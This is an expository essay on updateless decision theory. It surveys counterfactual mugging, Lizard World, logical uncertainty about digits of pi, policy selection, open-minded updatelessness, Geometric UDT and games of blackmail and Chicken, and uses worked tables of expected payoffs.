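Write ℓ for the prior probability of Lizard World, R for the lizards' reward and G for the average gain on Earth from being updateless. A policy of behaving updatefully wins R in Lizard World and loses G on Earth, so the agent refuses to pay Omega if

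ℓ × R > (1 − ℓ) × G.

If the agent expects one ordinary mugging on Earth, G is $4,950, and it refuses if the reward exceeds these amounts:

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward needed to change what the agent does on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $44,550 |
| 1% | $490,050 |
| One in a million | about $4.95 billion |

A lifetime of evidence that the agent lives on Earth changes none of these figures, because ℓ is the agent's probability before it observed anything. In the example with a new coin each week, the agent's answer mattered only in branches with the same record of tosses. But the lizards reward what the agent would do on Earth however long it has been there, so the link between its choices on Earth and the lizards' reward never weakens.

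The harm in Demski's example is fairly mild, since the agent on Earth only does what CDT or EDT would recommend anyway. But a broad prior includes many stranger worlds. The Solomonoff distribution, which Demski mentions, gives some probability to every world that a computer program could produce, and more to worlds with shorter programs. Some of those worlds will reward agents for giving away their savings on Earth or never carrying an umbrella.

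These demands cancel exactly only if each world that rewards an act has the same weight as a corresponding world that punishes it. One of the two may well have a shorter program, and therefore more weight. A limit on utility helps more. If no outcome can be worth more than $1 billion, a single world needs a prior probability above roughly one in 200,000 to outweigh a gain of $4,950 on Earth. Many less likely worlds could still outweigh it together.

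A narrow prior would exclude the lizards, but it might also exclude the truth, and an agent cannot learn anything its prior assigns zero probability. Demski therefore argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn. But he argues that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, because it will keep choosing actions that benefit worlds it has good evidence it is not in.

The claim that UDT pays Omega also depends on the agent's prior. The usual calculation treats the probabilities in the story as the whole prior. A more realistic agent has lived for some time and has gathered evidence that it faces this problem. We can conclude that it pays only if we assume that nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

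### Is a reason in the prior a good reason?

Demski imagines a critic who defends UDT by arguing that the agent departs from what is best in its own situation only when its prior gives it a reason to, namely a larger gain elsewhere. An agent that learned to ignore the lizards would be giving up a reward that it considered likely enough to pursue. Demski agrees, as long as one trusts the prior. But he argues that not every reason in a prior is a good one, and thinks that people who set up decision problems tend to assume that the prior describes the situation correctly.

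The critic answers that an agent has to trust its own prior, which is its best description of the world. By the agent's own calculation, no other beliefs would lead to better decisions. According to Demski, this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. For example, Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be better next year, without knowing what those beliefs are.

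In that case, the critic says, Alice can keep her prior, treat Bob's beliefs as something to observe, and choose a policy for responding to whatever they turn out to be. This works if her prior covers all the beliefs Bob might have, but they may be too many or too complicated for her to consider. The critic's argument is therefore sound for an agent whose prior already contains every possibility it will ever think of, but much weaker for one that must start acting before it can describe them all. Demski proposes open-minded updatelessness for this second kind of agent.

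Demski leaves open whether some rich prior would let an ordinary UDT agent learn. One approach is to assume that no branch can stay linked to another forever. Learning researchers often make a similar assumption, that the environment contains no deadly traps, because an agent cannot explore safely if any unfamiliar action might kill it. Demski also suggests that an agent with limited computing power might meet the condition automatically, since it can believe in only finitely many links at a time. But the problem descriptions don't rule out the lizards or a mugger who keeps using the same coin.

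### A digit of pi in place of the coin

A prior can also be poor because the agent has not done the mathematics. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as an uncomputed digit of pi. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 on learning that the digit was even.

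Omega can find out what the agent would do if a coin landed tails by running the agent's program with "tails" as the input. This may not work when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because the agent may work out the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent will then find that it is odd, and Omega won't learn what the agent would do if it were even. In Nesov's version, Omega therefore finds the part of the program that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "even", and runs the rest.

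The method matters a great deal. For an agent that initially gives odd and even equal probability, the policies have these average results:

| Policy | Omega runs the program unchanged | Omega replaces the result with "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | +$5,000 | $0 |
| Pay only if it is even | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If Omega leaves the program alone, the best policy is to pay only if the digit is odd. The agent then never pays, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is even. The problem resembles the original one only if Omega makes the replacement.

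Wei Dai objected in the comments that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true. He asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega's question were whether 0 is odd, and how Omega would work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. The answer seems to depend on how someone wrote Omega's program. Nesov replied that the digit of pi enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, whereas changing the parity of a small number would disturb nearly everything. This is a difference of degree, and Nesov was willing to extend the idea to facts as basic as whether 1 is even.

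Dai accepted that the problem is well defined if Omega asks what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, since that only requires running the agent's program on a different input. He later suggested another reason to pay in Nesov's version. An agent whose calculation returns "even" cannot tell whether the digit really is even or Omega altered the calculation, so it may be the altered copy, and paying could then earn the real agent $10,000. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to think that the digits of pi could have been different.

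Omega might also have picked a digit that it already knew to be even, a kind of cheating that a coin toss would rule out. With these stakes, the agent should pay unless its prior probability of such cheating is above about 98%. If the prize were $300, the limit would be 50%.

### Can an agent refuse to update on its own calculations?

To treat the digit like a coin, the agent would need a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after working out which statements are true. The LessWrong post *should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives a reason to want one. Suppose a programmer who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi is writing an agent that will be able to compute it. For the programmer, making the agent pay is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The programmer should accept the bet, and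 so should write an agent that pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even. To the agent, however, this looks like paying because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

An agent that has seen the coin land tails is certain of the result, just as it is certain that the digit is even. In a deterministic world, the coin could not have landed heads any more than the digit could have been odd. Nesov describes his example as a way of removing the intuition that only the coin could have turned out differently.

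A reply to the LessWrong post gives a better reason to treat the two differently. An ordinary observation shows a UDT agent only which of the worlds on its list it is in, and the list stays the same. A mathematical discovery can change what the agent expects to happen in every world on the list, or show that some of them are impossible, so it changes the value of whole policies. The commenter did not know how an agent should balance its earlier assessment against its later one, but leaned towards not paying.

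In practice, an agent also cannot ignore all its calculations, because it needs them to work out what each policy leads to and to rank the policies. It therefore has to decide how much calculation to take into account, and the policy it chooses can depend on where it stops. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of an enormous power of 2. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if the digit is odd it gives $90 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that has done no mathematics might give each case 50%, which makes a policy of paying worth −$5 on average. An agent that knows how leading digits are usually distributed would give an even digit only about 39%, since low digits such as 1 are the most common, and the policy is then worth nearly $16. An agent that has computed the digit is certain whether it is even or odd.

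Dai, who started the theory, counts this among its unsolved problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that it is not clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work.

### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One proposed compromise is for the agent to update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. A commenter on Demski's essay supports a similar division, in which an agent keeps its prior about physics but learns about logic. This agent pays Omega after a coin lands tails, but refuses once it has worked out that the digit of pi is even. Supporters of the compromise accept the loss from refusing because they expect muggings based on mathematical facts to be rare, and they think the compromise will never give the agent a reason to avoid thinking.

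That last claim is doubtful. Suppose the agent knows it will face a mugging that depends on a digit it has not yet computed. If it computes the digit and gets an even number, it will refuse to pay. Omega can foresee this, so computing the digit reduces the expected value of the game from $4,950 to zero, and the agent would rather not compute it. Good's theorem fails here for the same reason as before, except that the agent is avoiding a calculation instead of an observation.

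The compromise also does badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, because the agent works out by calculation what is in the opaque box. Updating on the result leaves it with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Soto's first objection is that calculations and observations are hard to tell apart, though he is unsure whether this matters in practice. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no sharp boundary separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The discussion of logical probabilities gives the example of a safe that can be opened only by solving a mathematical problem to get its combination. Not knowing what is in the safe is then much the same as not knowing the solution.

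A defender of the compromise can count whatever arrives through the agent's senses as an observation and whatever its program works out as a calculation. This rule is clear enough to build into a machine, but it makes the agent's choice depend on a difference that seems irrelevant. An agent that works out the digit of pi itself would refuse to pay Omega, but it would pay if it read the same digit off a pocket calculator.

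Soto is more worried that some other agents would not adopt the compromise, because they may see an advantage in not updating on certain calculations. A defender of the compromise can answer that an agent could make binding commitments in advance for the few cases where the compromise would cost it money, perhaps by building another agent to act for it. But the agent would have to choose these commitments before doing the calculations that might show which of them are mistakes.

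## Can an agent update on some facts and not on others?

In some problems, an ordinary updateless agent already behaves as if it had updated on part of its evidence. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before making the toss that counts. On tails Omega asks for $10, and on heads it may pay $100. (The paper has heads and tails the other way round.)

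In one version, Omega pays if the agent would have handed over the $10 after the same practice tosses. The agent then learns from those tosses, just as it learned from earlier muggings when Omega tossed a new coin every week. It hands over the $10 whenever the probability of heads, given the practice tosses, is above 1/11.

In the other version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged across all possible practice results. Suppose one practice result comes up 2% of the time. Paying after seeing that result adds two percentage points to the chance of getting the $100 when the final toss lands heads, which happens half the time. This policy gains $1 on average and costs at most 20 cents, so the agent pays whichever practice result it has seen.

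So the agent responds to the practice tosses only when Omega also takes them into account in its prediction. This doesn't help in Lizard World, where the lizards reward what the agent would do on Earth, no matter how much evidence it has gathered there. To escape such links, the agent needs a different rule for choosing its policy.

### A short calculation that guides a longer one

In Demski's policy selection, the method that handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a short early calculation chooses how the agent will use the results of a longer one. If the longer calculation runs for n steps, the short one runs for f(n) steps, where f(n) grows with n but more slowly. If f(n) is the square root of n, for example, the short calculation gets 100 steps when the longer one gets 10,000, and 1,000 steps when the longer one gets a million. When Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent pays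 if the digit takes more than f(n) steps to compute.

With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it chooses policies using cruder beliefs. Demski considers this a real trade-off. One suggestion is a chain of stages, each choosing how to use the next. This better protects the agent against learning too much too soon, but it gives the crudest stage more influence.

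Policy selection also handles XOR blackmail. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is about to strike, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1,000,000. Once the letter has arrived, paying proves that there will be no disaster, so an updateful EDT agent prefers to pay. But the disaster is equally likely under both policies. Refusing costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs $10,990, because a payer gets the letter and loses $1,000 in the 99% of cases with no disaster. At the early stage, the agent compares the policies before any letter arrives, so it chooses to refuse.

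The method apparently fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up only if the agent crosses as a random experiment to learn about its options. Demski sketches a proof that would lead an agent that reasons about its own proofs to conclude that crossing is bad, even when it isn't experimenting. Slowing the early stage only delays the failure, because a calculation that keeps growing will eventually find the proof. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

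The early stage can also keep learning throughout the agent's life, always staying well behind the later stage. The agent then follows a policy, such as paying Omega, for a long time but not necessarily forever.

### Updating after a delay

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two conditions for an agent that is updateless but still learns. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is that prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

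**Eventual Learning**: at each time t, the agent applies UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases without limit.

Learning-UDT means that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones UDT would recommend with Pₙ as its prior.

The first condition describes which beliefs the agent uses, and the second describes how it behaves. Because the second also applies to P₀, the agent must eventually act as an ordinary UDT agent would. It must also act as if it had started with any of its later beliefs. It can do both only if all these beliefs eventually lead to the same actions.

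To see what the conditions require, consider an agent that applies UDT to the beliefs it had ten weeks ago, and to its original prior during the first ten weeks. Omega visits every week, using either one toss for all the visits or a new toss of a fair coin each time:

| Omega's coin | Agent that updates at once | Agent that updates ten weeks late | Agent that never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for every week | Never pays | Pays for ten weeks, then stops | Always pays |
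| A new toss each week | Never pays | Always pays | Always pays |

If the coin is tossed only once and lands tails, the agent with the delay pays $1,000 in total. From the eleventh week, the beliefs it uses include that result, so it stops. If there is a new toss each week, the beliefs it uses are always too old to include that week's result, so it keeps paying. But they do include older tosses, and if Omega's coins hardly ever land heads, the agent will eventually notice and refuse. It also stops acting for the lizards' reward once its evidence that it lives on Earth is old enough to be included in the beliefs it uses.

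No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT with a single toss if the original prior gives heads an even chance. By P₀, the agent should pay in every late week, but by P₁, which includes the result, it should refuse in all of them. With new tosses, an agent that always pays satisfies the condition, because each Pₙ leaves the later tosses open. Learning-UDT therefore restricts the prior more than it restricts the decision procedure. The prior must not contain important permanent links between branches.

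Eventual Learning, by contrast, permits too much. An agent that updates immediately satisfies it, since f(t) = t increases without limit. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent facing new tosses would learn to pay. He does not firmly endorse the condition and uses it mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn.

Any fixed delay also creates a loophole. If Omega waited eleven weeks after the toss before asking for the money, the agent with the ten-week delay would refuse, and so would get nothing on heads either. This agent also does not endorse its own procedure. In the tenth week, it still thinks that paying in the eleventh is worth $4,950 on average, so it would gladly sign a contract to pay then.

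Demski raises this objection in the 2024 essay and answers that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own procedure either. That answer is weaker now, since Demski and colleagues have published such a proof for UDT 1.1. He also argues that a broad prior would contain so many nonsensical possibilities that an agent using it might change itself for bad reasons. This argument is still somewhat convincing, because an agent that judges a procedure by a poor prior may endorse a poor procedure.

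### Thinking of something new

An agent can also keep ignoring ordinary evidence but revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call thinking of a new possibility "awareness growth" and compare it to discovering a rule of a board game halfway through. The player had never considered the rule, which is different from assigning it a low probability.

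A closed-minded agent avoids changing its mind by sticking to its plan, whatever it later becomes aware of. The plan may then stop making sense, for example if a new rule forbids the next move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

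Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). The other driver moves first, and Alice sees the move before making her own. She loses 10 if both dare, 1 if she swerves while the other driver dares, and nothing if she dares and the other driver swerves.

At first Alice knows only of drivers who predict her policy perfectly and respond in whatever way is best for them. Against such a driver, her best policy is always to dare, since the driver foresees this and swerves. Then she sees the other driver dare. It occurs to her that some drivers might be "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is. Her two main policies now depend on what prior probability she should have given to meeting a crazy driver:

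| Prior probability of a crazy driver | Always dare | Swerve if the other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |

If she should have considered the two types equally likely, she swerves. If she should have given crazy drivers a probability of only 5%, she keeps daring, although the other car is already coming straight at her and she will crash. An updateful driver would swerve in either case, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The open-minded driver has changed her prior to include crazy drivers, but when she ranks her policies, she still ignores the fact that the other driver has dared.

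Open-mindedness gives other agents a new way to exploit Alice. If she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, a sane driver can dare deliberately to make her think of them. She then loses 1 against a driver who would otherwise have swerved. To prevent this, Macé and colleagues define a second version of open-mindedness, in which the agent changes its policy only if the change does not make it exploitable in this way. Alice would then always dare, which has an expected value of −5 under her revised prior if she thinks half of all drivers are crazy.

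They show that an agent cannot always be unexploitable and also do what is best by its revised prior. They prefer the second, and the figures support that choice. For someone who really believes that half of all drivers are crazy, giving way to an occasional bluff is a small loss compared with the crashes it avoids.

An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: open-mindedness may take more computing power, the agent may expect to form beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because it is easier to predict.

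The proposal's main gap is that it does not specify what prior the agent should have had. One popular idea, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities when a new possibility is added. If the agent considered one possibility twice as likely as another, it should still do so after adding a third. But critics have pointed out that thinking of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Macé and colleagues treat the rule for setting priors as something the agent already has.

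This kind of open-mindedness doesn't change what the agent does in counterfactual mugging. The agent knew from the start that the coin could land heads, so it learns nothing that would change its prior, and it pays every week even if Omega always uses the same toss. The lizards also remain a problem. If they were in the original prior, the agent doesn't revise their weight after years of ordinary life on Earth. If it first thinks of them after those years, it has to ask how likely they should have seemed at the beginning, and it may start to refuse Omega because of them.

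To give the lizards less weight, the agent would need to discover a better principle for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want to let agents revise these principles too but leave that for future work. In a 2024 essay, Demski goes further and argues that an agent should update on evidence about which prior is correct. By his standard, a coin is fair if its tosses naturally belong to a sequence with about half heads and no other pattern the agent could exploit. A single toss landing tails would then be no reason to give up the 50% probability, but a long run of tails would be.

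### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski supports this idea with a thought experiment. The designers of an AI know exactly what people value but still have to choose its prior. They have narrowed the choice to two and cannot tell which one people would endorse. Averaging the two could lead to a policy that is catastrophic according to the right one. The designers would therefore want the AI to find out which prior is right and act on it, instead of being updateless about the question.

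*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this into a procedure:

1. Split the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy that an updateful agent would follow. This is the fallback, written π_b.
3. Choose the policy π with the highest product of gains over the fallback, Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Here E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and the large Π denotes the product of the gains for all the hypotheses. The rule comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of each side's gain over having no deal. As one commenter noted, two losses also multiply to a positive number. The procedure must therefore also require that the policy does no worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.

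In Demski's example, an AI has to learn what people value. Its designers are sure that people value either puppies or rainbows, and they consider the two equally likely. The AI can tell which world it is in within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies.

If only the real world counts, UDT correctly recommends making whatever people turn out to value. That policy is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies.

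The result changes if the values also apply to the other world. Under the rainbow hypothesis, people then care equally about rainbows in their own world and about what the AI would have made in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". They may sound strange, but they don't require other worlds to be real. For example, someone in the rainbow world might run a detailed simulation of the puppy world, and people might care about what happens in it. With both hypotheses of this kind, the policies are worth:

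| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people do not value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT makes rainbows in both worlds. If people value puppies, the AI will find this out in three seconds and make rainbows anyway.

The fallback in Geometric UDT is to make what people value. Let R be the total amount of rainbows across the two worlds, from 0 to 2. The rainbow hypothesis gets 100R and the puppy hypothesis gets 90(2 − R). Under the fallback R is 1, so the product of the gains is

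100(R − 1) × 90(1 − R) = −9,000(R − 1)².

This is never positive, and is zero only when R is 1. No policy is better than the fallback under both hypotheses, so Geometric UDT keeps the fallback. It gives up 5 points of average value to protect each hypothesis from being ignored. UDT makes the opposite trade in counterfactual mugging, where it accepts a loss in one branch for a better average.

To see the bargaining at work, suppose that rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, so that filling it with them is worth 200 instead of 100 (this change is not in Demski's example). Both hypotheses can now gain:

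| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows (UDT) | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Fill the rainbow world with puppies, and the puppy world with three-quarters rainbows and one-quarter puppies (Geometric UDT) | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 |

The third policy has gains of 50 and 22.5, and no other policy has a higher product. An ordinary UDT agent would also consider this policy one of the best if its prior gave rainbows a probability of about 31% instead of 50%. In general, the policies that Geometric UDT picks can be justified by some prior, which Demski calls the fair prior, though it may differ from the agent's honest one. In the original example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of about 47%.

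### Is the protection worth the lower average?

The first commenter on the proposal thought UDT was right about the rainbows. If people would be just as happy to have their values satisfied in either world, the AI has no reason to find out which world is real and should make whichever product is cheaper.

Demski agreed that this is correct if "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" fully describes what people want. But if it describes their uncertainty about their true values, he argued, they should want the AI to satisfy those values, whatever they turn out to be. The commenter replied that the assumption that people care equally about both worlds brings back the original problem. Demski granted that the usual argument for having an AI learn people's values assumes that people don't care about other worlds in this way.

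He still thought that Geometric UDT was better by people's true values, whichever those are. This is true compared with the updateful fallback, since Geometric UDT does at least as well under every hypothesis, but it isn't true compared with UDT. If people value rainbows, UDT gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. Geometric UDT guarantees a minimum, but its average value is 5 points lower, and whether to accept that depends on whether one should maximise an average at all.

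Another commenter suggested a simpler way to remove the conflict, which is to design the AI to care only about matching its output to the values it observes in its own world. But Demski thinks human values may extend to other worlds, in which case this design would leave out part of them.

Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that unlikely hypotheses count for less. Measuring a hypothesis's utilities on a different scale multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which policy scores best. A commenter's objection that this version would favour unlikely hypotheses when the gains are below 1 therefore seems mistaken.

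### What the split decides

In Geometric UDT, which facts the agent is updateless about depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging. The fallback is to refuse, which yields $0 under either hypothesis. Paying would gain $10,000 under heads but lose $100 under tails, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, the agent maximises only the average gain, which is $4,950 if it pays, so it pays.

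Demski noticed in 2024 that bargaining has this effect, because nothing the agent does in the heads branch can benefit the tails branch in return. He imagined that the agent might still pay sometimes as part of a larger bargain. For example, if a second Omega offered the same game on the same toss with the sides swapped, a policy of paying both Omegas would gain $9,900 whichever way the coin landed. Geometric UDT would then accept that policy even if it treated heads and tails as separate hypotheses.

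The procedure gives no rule for making the split, and the choice can have odd results in Lizard World. One possible split treats Earth and Lizard World as two hypotheses, with both sides of Omega's coin included in the first. The lizards reward updateful behaviour and the fallback is updateful, so the agent already gets their full reward under the fallback. Paying Omega on Earth would lose that reward and make the outcome worse under the second hypothesis, so the agent refuses.

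It refuses however small the reward is and however unlikely Lizard World is. Lizards with a prior probability of one in a million would have to offer an ordinary UDT agent billions of dollars to sway it, but they could sway this one with a dollar. The procedure does better against worlds that reward strange behaviour, such as never carrying an umbrella. The fallback on Earth is to carry one when rain is likely, and the agent will not give this up unless there is some gain on Earth in return.

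Demski himself points out another failure, which occurs when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the designers add two hypotheses to the ones about puppies and rainbows, one on which paperclips are good and one on which they are equally bad. Any policy that improves on the fallback for one of these makes things worse for the other. The only policies that harm neither leave both with a gain of zero, which makes the product of all the gains zero. The procedure is therefore indifferent between the fallback and a policy that would be much better for both puppies and rainbows. A pair that is only approximately opposed causes similar trouble.

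If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can do better under one without doing worse under another, so there is nothing to bargain over. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning produces the hypotheses, because it tends to produce a very broad set. He suggests that the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes what people really value. The agent would ignore the other hypotheses, but Demski does not say how it should choose which to leave out.

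## Does the policy still pay when other agents also choose policies?

The predictors in the earlier problems follow fixed rules, so the agent can work out how each of its policies will fare. A blackmailer or a rival has its own aims and may also be choosing a policy. Updateless choice does best when the other side looks at the agent's policy and then responds to it.

### Refusing a blackmailer

Soares and Fallenstein describe such a case, called counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher will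 deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

A CDT agent that finds the virus in place pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never sees the virus and loses nothing.

Real blackmailers may misjudge their victims or not care what they will do. Suppose some of them deploy the virus whatever they predict, and the agent can't tell which kind it is facing. Paying then costs $100 million every time, while refusing costs $150 million, but only against the blackmailers who strike regardless. The average results per blackmailer are:

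| Blackmailers who strike regardless | Always pay | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$100 million | $0 |
| 10% | −$100 million | −$15 million |
| 50% | −$100 million | −$75 million |
| Two-thirds | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| 90% | −$100 million | −$135 million |

Refusing loses more on average than giving in once more than two-thirds of blackmailers would strike anyway. The limit on that share is the demand divided by the damage. If the crash would cost the agent $1 billion, the limit would be 10%. The one-in-a-million limit for Schwarz's victim follows from the same rule.

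An agent that could recognise reckless blackmailers would do even better by paying them and refusing the others. A comment on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares this kind of danger to a boulder, which UDT and FDT agents dodge if dodging doesn't cause more boulders to come. But a calculating blackmailer then has a reason to pretend to be reckless, or to become so.

A known refuser may also attract threats if the blackmailer has other victims to frighten. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist so that carrying out the threat will frighten the other nineteen. In this example, losing $150 million on one refuser would be a good investment if it kept the other nineteen paying $100 million each, but a terrible one if they all refused. Whether refusal protects an agent can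 therefore depend on what the other victims do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also discusses how carrying out threats affects a threatener's reputation. Its author expects it to hurt that reputation more often than help it, but is far from sure.

Choosing policies is not enough to make an agent refuse blackmail if the researcher works from an old copy of its code. In a variant called retro blackmail, the agent can modify itself after the researcher has taken its original code but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. An updateless CDT agent still pays, because nothing it does now can cause a change in the copy. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent expecting this kind of blackmail might spend $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. To refuse, the agent has to recognise that the copy will reason as it does, which is the second idea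 in Dai's theory.

### Giving up subgame perfection

Game theorists would draw counterfactual blackmail as a game with two moves. The researcher deploys the virus or doesn't, and if the virus is there, the agent pays or refuses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has two:

1. The researcher deploys the virus, and the agent would pay.
2. The researcher does nothing, and the agent would refuse.

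Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning each player's strategy is also optimal from every later point in the game, including points the players never reach. The second equilibrium fails because an agent that found the virus would lose less by paying. The agent's refusal to pay is like a non-credible threat, which *Credible Threats* (2025) defines as a choice it would not be in a player's interest to carry out. A player who works backwards from the last move, as the sophisticated agent does, always reaches the first equilibrium.

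An updateless agent reaches the second equilibrium by dropping the requirement that it play optimally at every later point. Its refusal is credible as long as the researcher can tell that it really has this policy. But a blackmailer can drop the requirement too, which makes a threat credible even if carrying it out would hurt the blackmailer.

In 1984, Derek Parfit argued that among people who can read each other's dispositions and otherwise never act against their own interests, someone who always carries out threats can enslave the rest. The others can defend themselves by becoming people who always ignore threats. In Parfit's story, one of two people on an island rules the other with a bomb that would kill them both. The slave wins his freedom by becoming a threat-ignorer, but the other later forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they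 both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that last threat. An updateless agent would see the refusal as following a good policy in a case where it happened to turn out badly.

Now let the researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's problem choose a policy as well. Each cell gives the researcher's result and then the agent's, in millions of dollars:

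| | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy only if the agent will pay | +100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Deploy regardless | +100, −100 | −150, −150 |

If the researcher learns the agent's policy before choosing, the agent should refuse to pay. If the agent learns the researcher's policy first, the researcher should deploy regardless, and the agent then does best to pay. If the agent commits to refusing and the researcher commits to deploying regardless, each without knowing the other's choice, they both lose $150 million.

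### Two drivers who both commit

Chicken, in which each of two drivers can swerve or dare, has the same danger in a more symmetrical form. With these payoffs, the agent's first and the other driver's second, crashing is by far the worst result:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Agent dares | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski says that an updateless agent has an advantage over updateful ones in the game of Chicken, because they swerve once they see that its policy is always to go straight.

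A more careful policy would be to look first and swerve only if the other driver has committed to daring. But a driver who knows of this policy can safely commit to daring, so the agent gets −1. How the two policies compare depends on how many drivers will respond to the agent's policy and how many have already committed to daring:

| Drivers already committed to daring | Always dare | Look first |
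|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −1 |
| About 18% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −1 |

An agent whose prior is that 5% of drivers are committed should therefore commit to daring. If every driver has this prior and reasons the same way, they all commit and they all get −10. Each chose the best policy given its prior, but the prior was wrong because the others reasoned the same way. Drivers who learned from past encounters would soon notice the crashes, but an agent that had permanently fixed its policy beforehand would not respond to them.

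Demski compares the situation to two people writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. An updateless agent tries to choose before it learns what the other will do, but it also wants to know how the other will respond to its choice. When two such agents meet, he writes, "It's a race to make the most uninformed decision." Copies of one agent can avoid this because they share a prior, but different agents may not share one. Demski thinks they would have to learn from real or imagined rounds of play which equilibrium they are in. Even then, they may not reach a good one, because repeated games usually have many equilibria, including very bad ones.

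Exact copies that consider the logical consequences of their choice should do well in Chicken, because they always choose alike and so get 0 if they swerve or −10 if they dare. But *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a policy-choosing algorithm that crashes into its own copy. The algorithm is part of asymptotic decision theory, the earlier proposal that solves Agent Simulates Predictor. It tests each strategy in a model where the other driver sees that strategy and responds to it. Daring looks best because the modelled driver learns to swerve, but the real copy runs the same test and also dares. The suggested remedy is to reject any model that doesn't match reality once the agent has adopted the policy the model recommends. That would rule out this model, since it predicts a higher payoff than the agent can get, but the theory might then fail to solve Agent Simulates Predictor.

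Perhaps an updateless agent should refuse to swerve for anyone who became reckless in order to exploit it. A commenter on Demski's post argues that if the agent would crash into such a driver, a calculating opponent has no reason to become one. Another replies that this requires the agent to ignore what it deduces about the opponent, and that nobody knows how to build an agent that does so in general. The second commenter would not swerve against a UDT agent powerful enough to simulate people, and the agent, having deduced this, would swerve.

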